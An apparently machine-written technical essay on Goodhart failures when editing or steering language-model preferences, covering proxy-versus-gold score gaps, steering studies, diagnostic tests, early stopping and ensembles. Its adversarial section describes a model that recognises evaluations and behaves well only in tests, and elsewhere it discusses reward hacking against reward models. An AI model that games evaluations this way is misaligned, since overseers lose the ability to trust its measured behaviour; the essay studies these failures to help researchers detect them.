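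Gao and colleagues used the four variants to interpret their law for best-of-n sampling, in which the gold gain is $d(a-b\,d)$ and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d$. If $k$ is its slope, the gap between proxy and gold is

$$kd-d(a-b\,d)=(k-a)\,d+b\,d^2.$$

Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to regressional Goodhart, because noise accounts for a constant share of every proxy gain. They attribute the second term mostly to extremal Goodhart.

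With $k=1.5$, $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gap at $d=1$ is 0.7, of which 0.5 is regressional and 0.2 extremal. At the gold peak, $d=2.5$, the two parts are 1.25 each. At $d=5$ the gold gain is back to zero, and the extremal part is 5 out of a total gap of 7.5.

They argue that well-behaved noise alone can't explain why gold fell while the proxy was still rising. They suspect that optimization led to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For instance, a proxy may learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which fits this explanation if size makes a reward model more robust to unfamiliar responses.

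Kwa and colleagues' evidence for light tails also favours the extremal reading over heavy-tailed noise, although they tested different reward models. But the split is less exact than the equation suggests. A straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly, so $k$ has no precise value. Causal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues expected to look like noise in their experiments, could also account for part of the first term. For example, if informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a policy that only adds length gains less quality than its reward suggests.

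According to their law, a developer who trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons partway through reduces the loss from the bend but leaves the regressional shortfall unchanged.

In preference editing, a gap between the proxy and gold scores that grows steadily from the start suggests noise or an edit that only partly reaches the preference. A later downward bend in the gold curve suggests that the relation between the two scores has broken down.

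### Causal: the edit changes the answer

A teacher who changes students' recorded grades raises the measure of learning without anyone learning more. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. A preference edit can do something similar if it changes how the model turns a preference into an answer letter without changing the preference itself. If the edit does nothing else, the A/B score rises and the gold score stays flat from the start.

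Other causal failures are less clear-cut. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skills before two tests. Scores on both may rise, but the remaining differences between students then depend more on other things, so one test predicts the other less well. In a preference edit, the gold curve would level off once there are no more changes that raise both scores.

An edit can also mix real change and manipulation in a constant ratio. If two thirds of each point gained on the A/B questions comes from a changed preference and one third from a habit of picking certain answers, a proxy gain of 3 brings a gold gain of 2. The noise example gives the same result, so the curve can't distinguish the two explanations.

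*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a criterion for identifying causal Goodhart: it disappears when people pick cases that already have a high proxy score instead of raising the score themselves. If copies of the model that happen to score high on the A/B questions also write better plans, but copies edited to score just as high don't, then the edit raised the score through something other than the preference.

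### Steering that followed the old letters

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from steering. The team, which is not the one that ran the reward-model experiments, used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. They used contrastive activation addition to build directions from one label towards another.

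They then kept each direction fixed and changed only what the letters stood for. If A now means expected and C means taboo, a direction that represents "expected" should push the model towards A, while one that represents only the letter should still push it towards C.

The table shows the average effects for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the starting answer, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length.

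| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original mapping, the two effects are identical, so a team that tested only that mapping could have attributed the whole 4.63 to meaning. Under every other mapping, steering moved the model toward the old letters more than toward the intended meaning, and under two of those mappings it moved the model away from the intended meaning.

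The last three rows give a rough estimate of how much the letters and the meaning each contributed. Each of these mappings swaps a different pair of labels. If their effects add, averaging the three rows cancels the effect of the letters from the meaning column and the effect of the meaning from the letter column. The averages are 3.63 for the letters and 0.92 for the meaning, and their sum, 4.55, is close to the original 4.63, which supports the assumption that the effects add. Roughly four fifths of the original gain therefore seems to have followed the letters.

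Further tests by Gao, Peng and colleagues point to the same mechanism. The effect depended mainly on the options' letters, not the rows where they appeared, and it shrank when the options were relabeled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. The researchers also isolated the part of each direction that most affects the choice between letters. This part made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect on the original letters.

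Taking the direction from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and options, nearly eliminated the effects on both the old letters and the intended meaning. This removed the fault but did not produce a working edit. Averaging directions from all six mappings worked better. It reduced the influence of the old letters in all four models, and in Llama and Gemma the meaning became the stronger influence. Compared with the original direction, the averaged one had a much smaller effect under the original mapping, the trained format (1.26 instead of 4.62), but a larger effect when the model answered with the label itself instead of a letter (3.91 instead of 2.85).

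Some results went the other way. In a fuller test that varied the letters, the row order and the mapping, Qwen followed the meaning more than the old letters, by 0.65. It also did so under all five new mappings on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the other three models favoured the old letters. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect on the meaning was positive and larger than the effect on the letters under all five new mappings.

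Social Chemistry may differ because of its subject, but Gao, Peng and colleagues also steered at earlier layers for it in three of the four models. On NormBank, steering halfway through the models also favoured the meaning, and steering favoured the letters only at later layers. The choice of layer may therefore explain part of the difference.

NormBank measures judgments about social norms, not preferences between outcomes, and these tests used a fixed steering strength. They show that an intervention can act mainly on the answer letters, but they do not show that a gold curve would stay flat as steering strength increased.

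### Refusal and sycophancy in free answers

Asking each question in both letter orders rules out a preference for one letter as the sole cause of a gain, but the gain may still not carry over to free answers. Gao, Peng and colleagues also tested published steering directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama-2 chat models. They measured the change in the A/B margin and had three language models rate free answers from 0 to 10. On a sample of 180 answers, these ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings.

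| Behaviour | A/B change, 7B | A/B change, 13B | Free-answer change, both models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +3.81 | +1.60 | 0.84 to 2.44 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | +3.76 | −0.13 | −0.54 to 0.18 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | +1.11 | 0.57 to 1.75 |

Refusal fits the causal pattern. Steering made the models much more likely to pick the refusing option, but they didn't refuse more in their own written answers, even though that test used twice the steering strength. When the researchers swapped the A and B labels in the hallucination and refusal tests, the A/B effect was still 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size, so a preference for one letter can't explain the difference.

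One of the three judges reported an average change in refusal of exactly zero, with an interval of zero width, so the models may have complied with nearly every prompt at any strength. In that case, the test had little chance of detecting a moderate change. Raj's free answers also showed no rise in refusal, which makes the result more credible but doesn't rule out that possibility.

Sycophancy shows the opposite problem. The A/B score didn't rise, but the free answers became more sycophantic, clearly in the 7-billion-parameter model and less certainly in the larger one. A team that relied on the A/B score would have discarded a direction that worked. Hallucination rose on both measures, though the rise in free answers was clear only in the 13-billion-parameter model.

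### Adversarial: the model answers for the test

Manheim and Garrabrant use the "cobra effect" to illustrate how an agent with its own goals responds to a measure. In the story, which may not be true, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. For a preference edit, the agent would be the model. It might recognize an A/B question as a test of its values, choose poverty relief because the test rewards that choice, and follow other priorities when a task looks like ordinary work.

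This differs from a letter habit because the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognizes a test. The gap should therefore depend on which gold instrument is used. Suppose an edit raises the A/B score by 30 points and the score on a values questionnaire by 25. Spending plans improve by 20 points when the request mentions an evaluation, but by only 2 when the same request is part of a routine bookkeeping job. A team with only the questionnaire would conclude that the edit had worked.

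The questionnaire is also closer in format to the A/B questions than the bookkeeping job is, so poor transfer between formats could produce part of this pattern. The difference between the two kinds of spending plan is more informative, because the task is the same and only the signs of a test differ.

The gap could also open abruptly. A model that can't tell tests from ordinary use can't treat them differently, and its proxy and gold scores may rise together. Once it can tell them apart, further training on the A/B questions may teach it only how to behave in tests. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that such strategies might suddenly break the trends they had measured. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes an extreme version, in which an AI system does what people want only until it has enough power to do otherwise.

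Researchers have found that some language models can often tell evaluations from ordinary use, and some behave differently when they do. This makes the adversarial explanation possible, but it doesn't show that a preference edit would cause such behaviour. A weaker explanation is that the model has learned different habits for test-like prompts, which would produce the same scores without any goal behind them.

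*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. It also notes, with less conviction, that this category is defined in terms of agents while the others are defined statistically. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an agent can cause any of the other failures. An adversarial model could therefore produce almost any curve, so a single gold curve can't show that a model is adversarial.

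### What each shape suggests

Several variants can produce the same curve, so its shape can narrow down the explanations but not identify a single one. A plateau is especially ambiguous because too little training data can also cause one, as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues.

| Gold score while the proxy rises | Variant suggested | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a steady fraction of the proxy gain | Regressional | Weak, because an edit that partly bypasses the preference gives the same line |
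| Rises, then falls back towards its starting level | Extremal, or regressional with heavy-tailed error | Moderate that high proxy scores have stopped tracking the goal, weak as to which variant is responsible |
| Rises, then falls well below its starting level | Extremal | Moderate, because independent noise can't do this but general damage to the model can |
| Flat from the start | Causal | Moderate if the gold instrument is known to respond to the preference, otherwise weak |
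| Rises, then levels off | Causal, once the changes that raise both scores run out | Weak, because too little training data can have the same effect |
| Falls behind suddenly, or only on tasks that don't look like tests | Adversarial | Weak from one curve, moderate if removing the signs of a test from the same task changes the result |

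## Telling the causes apart and deciding where to stop

In the invented training run, agreement in the spending plans rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.60, while the A/B score kept rising. Extremal Goodhart, memorized labels, or general damage to the model would each explain the fall. A plateau has just as many possible causes. The possible causes would produce different results in further measurements, most of which take fewer resources than the training run.

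| Gold score | Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | Noise in the A/B score | Fresh A/B items | The late A/B gain mostly disappears |
| Levels off | No room left on the gold scale | Tell the edited model outright to favour the target | The gold score barely rises |
| Levels off | Too few preference labels | Retrain on several times as many questions | The gold score levels off higher |
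| Levels off | The edit is complete | Give the gold task to the source of the training targets | It scores about the same as the edited model |
| Levels off or falls | A habit tied to the answer letters | Re-encoded options | The A/B gain shrinks |
| Levels off or falls | Recognition of tests | The same task in a less test-like setting | The preference appears mainly where the task looks like a test |
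| Falls | Memorized labels | Fresh A/B items, then more votes per label | The score on fresh items falls too, and more votes reduce both falls |
| Falls | General damage | A capability battery (a set of tests of general ability) | Ability falls at the same checkpoints |
| Falls | A gold instrument that has stopped working | A second gold instrument | The second score doesn't fall |
| Falls | Extremal Goodhart | All the tests for a fall | Fresh A/B scores rise, ability holds and both gold scores fall |

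Extremal Goodhart has no test of its own, so a team diagnoses it by ruling out the other causes. The diagnosis is only as reliable as the tests used to rule them out.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

A model overfits when it learns quirks specific to its training questions, which makes it worse on new questions of the same kind. In overoptimization, the proxy score on new questions keeps improving while the gold score falls.

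The simulated citizens' assembly shows how overfitting could arise in a preference edit. Mazeika and colleagues collected six votes per question. If the simulated population is evenly split, the share of six votes for one option has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{6}} \approx 0.20,$$

and about 22% of such questions get a 5–1 or 6–0 vote by chance. Suppose the model correctly answers 50–50 on a question with a 5–1 vote. Its training loss there is 0.69. Memorizing the vote lowers the loss to 0.45, but the expected loss on six fresh votes rises from 0.69 to 0.99. Once the model has learned the general pattern, memorization like this could account for much of the remaining improvement.

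Fresh questions can help separate the two problems. Suppose accuracy on the training questions rises from 0.95 to 0.99 late in the run. If accuracy on fresh questions falls from 0.92 to 0.88, overfitting may explain the worse spending plans. If it rises from 0.92 to 0.94, the model is learning something that applies to A/B questions in general, such as a habit of picking whichever option mentions poverty. Fresh questions in the same format can't reveal that habit, because it raises accuracy on them too.

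Collecting more votes is a more direct test of memorized noise. With 24 votes per question, the standard error halves to 0.10, and only about 1 in 650 evenly split questions gets a majority of 5 to 1 or more. The team can then retrain with the new targets. If vote noise caused the fall in gold, the fall should shrink or come later, whereas a format-specific habit should persist. Extra votes from the same language model reduce sampling noise but not any bias in how it plays the citizens.

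### Checking a plateau

A plateau may mean that the model has reached its soft targets and the edit is finished. The team can check this by having the simulated citizens write spending plans themselves. If 67% of their plans give poverty relief the largest share, a complete edit should also produce 67%, and a higher figure would be an overshoot.

A shortage of labels is harder to establish as the cause. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the limit on the gold gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the same law held for a preference edit, going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to 4,000 would raise the limit by only about 10%. A gold gain of 0.12 would become 0.13, a difference too small to detect reliably with 400 spending plans. So a team that retrains on four times as many questions and sees no improvement has learned little about whether a shortage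 of labels is the cause.

Noise in the A/B score matters most if the team used that score to choose settings. Part of the late gain is then luck and disappears on fresh items. The real improvement was smaller than the original curve suggested, so there was less for the gold score to reflect.

### Checking a fall

A capability battery is the usual test for general damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models by changing their internal features, which lowered their accuracy on academic multiple-choice questions. The loss was modest for styles such as "concise" and "diplomatic", where accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within 5 to 10 points of normal, but severe for emotional and creative styles. The paper also tested plain prompting and attributes most of the damage to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours themselves. A team can use the same control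 by prompting the unedited model to favour poverty relief as strongly as the edited one does. If the prompted model still writes good plans, the preference itself isn't causing the edited model's plans to get worse.

Tests of knowledge and reasoning can miss other kinds of damage. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that steering for corrigibility, power-seeking or self-awareness made three models comply with harmful requests more often. Removing a single direction from the steering vectors brought compliance near or below its original level and largely preserved the intended effect. The battery should therefore also test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

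The gold instrument may also fail under strong steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that a judge can score degenerate text as the target behaviour, for example by counting nonsense as hallucination. This error raises the gold score and can hide a fall, so the paper has its judge score each answer on a second axis too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a similar failure in an automatic check. Under strong steering, the check gave misleading results, and the model drifted into phrases such as "you have long since stopped" instead of answering the question. The researchers therefore read the high-scoring outputs themselves. Any team can do the same for a few dozen answers from its best and last checkpoints.

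A second gold instrument is a stronger check, but the two can disagree even when both work, because the edit may affect their tasks differently. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) steered two models towards various writing traits and found that the effects changed considerably between the setting used to tune the steering and two ordinary tasks, summarizing and writing emails. A tweet-like style became much stronger, while second-person narration carried over poorly. If both scores fall, a broken instrument is much less likely to be the cause.

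Training on two-option questions can also change a broader response habit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) trained models towards answering "Yes" and then used other benchmarks to measure how readily they acted. The training shifted this readiness in Qwen3-8B but not in gemma-3-12b. A gold score could move for the same reason, even if the model's preference hasn't changed. The gold set can detect this if half its items require action to satisfy the preference and half require restraint. A change in preference raises the score on both halves, while a general increase in readiness to act raises it on the action items and lowers it on the restraint items.

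Giving the options new labels tests for a narrower habit, one that depends on the original labels. Mazeika and colleagues found that new labels barely affected the unedited GPT-4o. If an edited version of such a model loses much of its gain under new labels, the edit probably made it sensitive to them.

Mazeika and colleagues also placed preference questions after long software-engineering logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again changed little. This is a good check on the effect of context, but the models still had to answer "A" or "B", so the test was hardly disguised. A stricter version would build the choice into the engineering task.

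### Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score

Stopping at the checkpoint with the highest gold score makes that score a target for selection, so it overstates how good the checkpoint is.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each gold score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.024, which is about right for 400 spending plans. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the winner looks too good by

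$$1.54 \times 0.024 \approx 0.037.$$

The score of the last checkpoint has no such bias. A flat gold curve will therefore seem to fall by 0.037 on average between its highest point and the last checkpoint, and a careless team could report this as overoptimization.

If the errors at any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the invented run, every checkpoint received the same 400 requests, and the number of plans that changed implies a correlation of about 0.58. The bias is then about 0.024. Real differences between the checkpoints reduce it further, because chance then decides the winner less often. A larger search increases it. With 100 equally good combinations of layer and steering strength and independent errors, the bias would be 0.060.

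*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* avoided this bias by choosing the layer for steering on 50 pairs of tasks and measuring the effect on 150 others. Splitting the gold items the same way gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but only on that kind of item. If the judge favours long plans, a checkpoint that writes them will have an inflated score on both halves, so the split won't reveal the problem.

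Teams still have a good reason to tune on the gold measure. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, steering every model towards action with a fixed sign lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the sign and strength from a few labelled examples of each benchmark reversed all but one of those losses. But those examples had then become part of the intervention, so they could no longer serve as independent evidence about it.

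A cautious rule is to stop at the earliest checkpoint whose gold score is within one standard error of the highest. In the invented run, this means stopping at step 100 instead of at the peak at step 200, which halves the training and is expected to lower the gold score only slightly.

### A third instrument, used once

Once the team has used the gold score to help choose a checkpoint, it needs a third instrument to measure how good that checkpoint is. This instrument should meet the same conditions as the gold instrument but be likely to fail in different ways. For example, if the gold instrument is a language model that judges spending plans, the third might record how the trained model divides money through a simulated payment tool, with no judge involved.

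The team fixes the third instrument before training, applies it only to the unedited model and the chosen checkpoint, and accepts the result even if it is disappointing. If the team tries another checkpoint because of that result, the third instrument has become part of the selection, and the team will need a fourth to evaluate the next choice.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for this precaution. They evaluated policies with both a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and a prompted language model, PaLM 2, that had not seen those data. The prompted judge revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the original. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance. An evaluator trained on an edit's A/B labels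 could also overestimate it.

### How well early stopping works

How well early stopping works depends on the signal that triggers it. *EvalStop* (2026) compared several rules for ending reinforcement-learning runs that had begun to exploit their reward models. Rules that stopped every run at a fixed point saved the most computation, but they also ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38.3% of the exploiting runs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in both. A rule based on an independent evaluation wrongly stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward models. These results are a reason not to stop a preference edit when the A/B loss flattens.

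*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of the standard method, with or without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a KL penalty affects gold reward much as early stopping does. The findings may differ because the detector stopped training at a better point. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 also decided which responses counted as hacking, so a different final judge would have made the evidence stronger.

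Stopping early can't help if the gold score falls from the first step, as verdicts apparently did in the conformity edits. It can do harm if the gold score falls at first and recovers later. Stopping early also doesn't change what the model learns from the questions, so much of the A/B gain at a checkpoint from before the peak may already come from habits.

### Hedging against a misleading proxy

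Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n sampling to an auction, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Their remedy is soft best-of-n, which relies less on the top score by drawing a candidate response at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda P}$, where $P$ is the proxy score. At $\lambda = 0$ the proxy has no influence, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n.

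With unlimited candidates, the average gold score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[G] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(G, P),$$

where the covariance is over the responses that the current $\lambda$ selects. Raising $\lambda$ therefore helps for as long as higher proxy scores still go with higher gold scores among those responses. The peak comes where the covariance reaches zero. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds this point from a sample of responses that have both scores.

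In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned version earned about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n. The later *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from applying soft selection to models that choose actions from images and instructions, with 75 candidates at a time. No single setting gave the best results for both safe task completion and constraint violations under every type of proxy error.

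HedgeTune can't be applied directly to a preference edit because it needs a proxy score and a gold score for the same response, and here the proxy scores only A/B answers while the gold measure scores only spending plans. The method also uses gold scores to choose $\lambda$, so an unbiased estimate of the result would still require data that wasn't used in that choice.

### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

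An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average:

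$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5).$$

With a quarter of the labels reversed, the plain average still led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but neither of the cautious rules did, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. The ensembles also improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

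Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic about ensembles. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest proxies were used to choose summaries, the win rates were 90% for the first kind, 87.3% for the second and 85.3% for single models. But all the members of an ensemble could make the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries also doubled in length. These results probably differ from those of Coste and colleagues because randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular feature, while human data contain patterns that every member can learn and exaggerate.

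For a preference edit, five sets of A/B questions would be a poor ensemble, because all five would reward the same letter habits. A/B choices, numerical ratings and short written answers would be more diverse. Suppose a checkpoint gains 30, 28 and 5 points on these three instruments. The average gain is 21, but the lowest is 5, so if a team trains on the lowest score, exploiting the A/B format alone won't raise it much. The variance rule depends on the units of the gains, because variance is in squared units. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its result is −43 if the gains are in points but 0.20 if they are fractions. Any instrument used in training can no longer serve as gold.

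A pessimistic estimate discounts scores where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this by limiting the chi-squared divergence from the original model:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1.$$

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours responses that the original model almost never gives. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds almost no KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore stops a policy from reaching a high reward by making rare, high-scoring responses more common, which a KL penalty would barely discourage.

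Huang and colleagues prove that their method doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows, while best-of-n eventually can. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then declined, while their method avoided the decline. Their method still needs its limit set to a suitable strength, and no algorithm can make up for a poor proxy. For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the proxy's mean squared error is 0.01, and the best policy uses only the 4% of the original model's responses that are good. In the worst case, any method then falls short of that policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{25 \times 0.01} \approx 0.13$.

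A chi-squared limit, like a KL limit, would offer little protection if it covered only A/B answers. When a model starts out undecided between A and B, the chi-squared divergence on the answer letter can't exceed 1, so the team would have to apply the limit to longer answers.

### What researchers have tried on edits

No published study appears to have tested a reward-style ensemble, HedgeTune or a chi-squared limit on a preference edit while tracking a gold score. Dierking and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their preference edit, but invalid answers were dropped, so it is hard to say which setting was best. Averaging steering directions over several letter mappings is close to training on several instruments, but the researchers who tried it steered judgments about social norms, not preferences.

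Li and Kasneci's repair is the closest example of optimizing an edit against several measures at once. They searched for a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the steering effect changed and how often the model refused harmless requests. The repair also worked on kinds of attack not used in the search. They judged the steering effect from open-ended answers. Their aim was to remove a side effect, so the results don't show whether the same approach would narrow a proxy-gold gap.

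A direct test would train two copies of a model by equal amounts, one on A/B questions alone and the other on A/B questions, ratings and short written answers. Spending plans would supply the gold curve for both copies, and the simulated payment task would measure the final checkpoints once.
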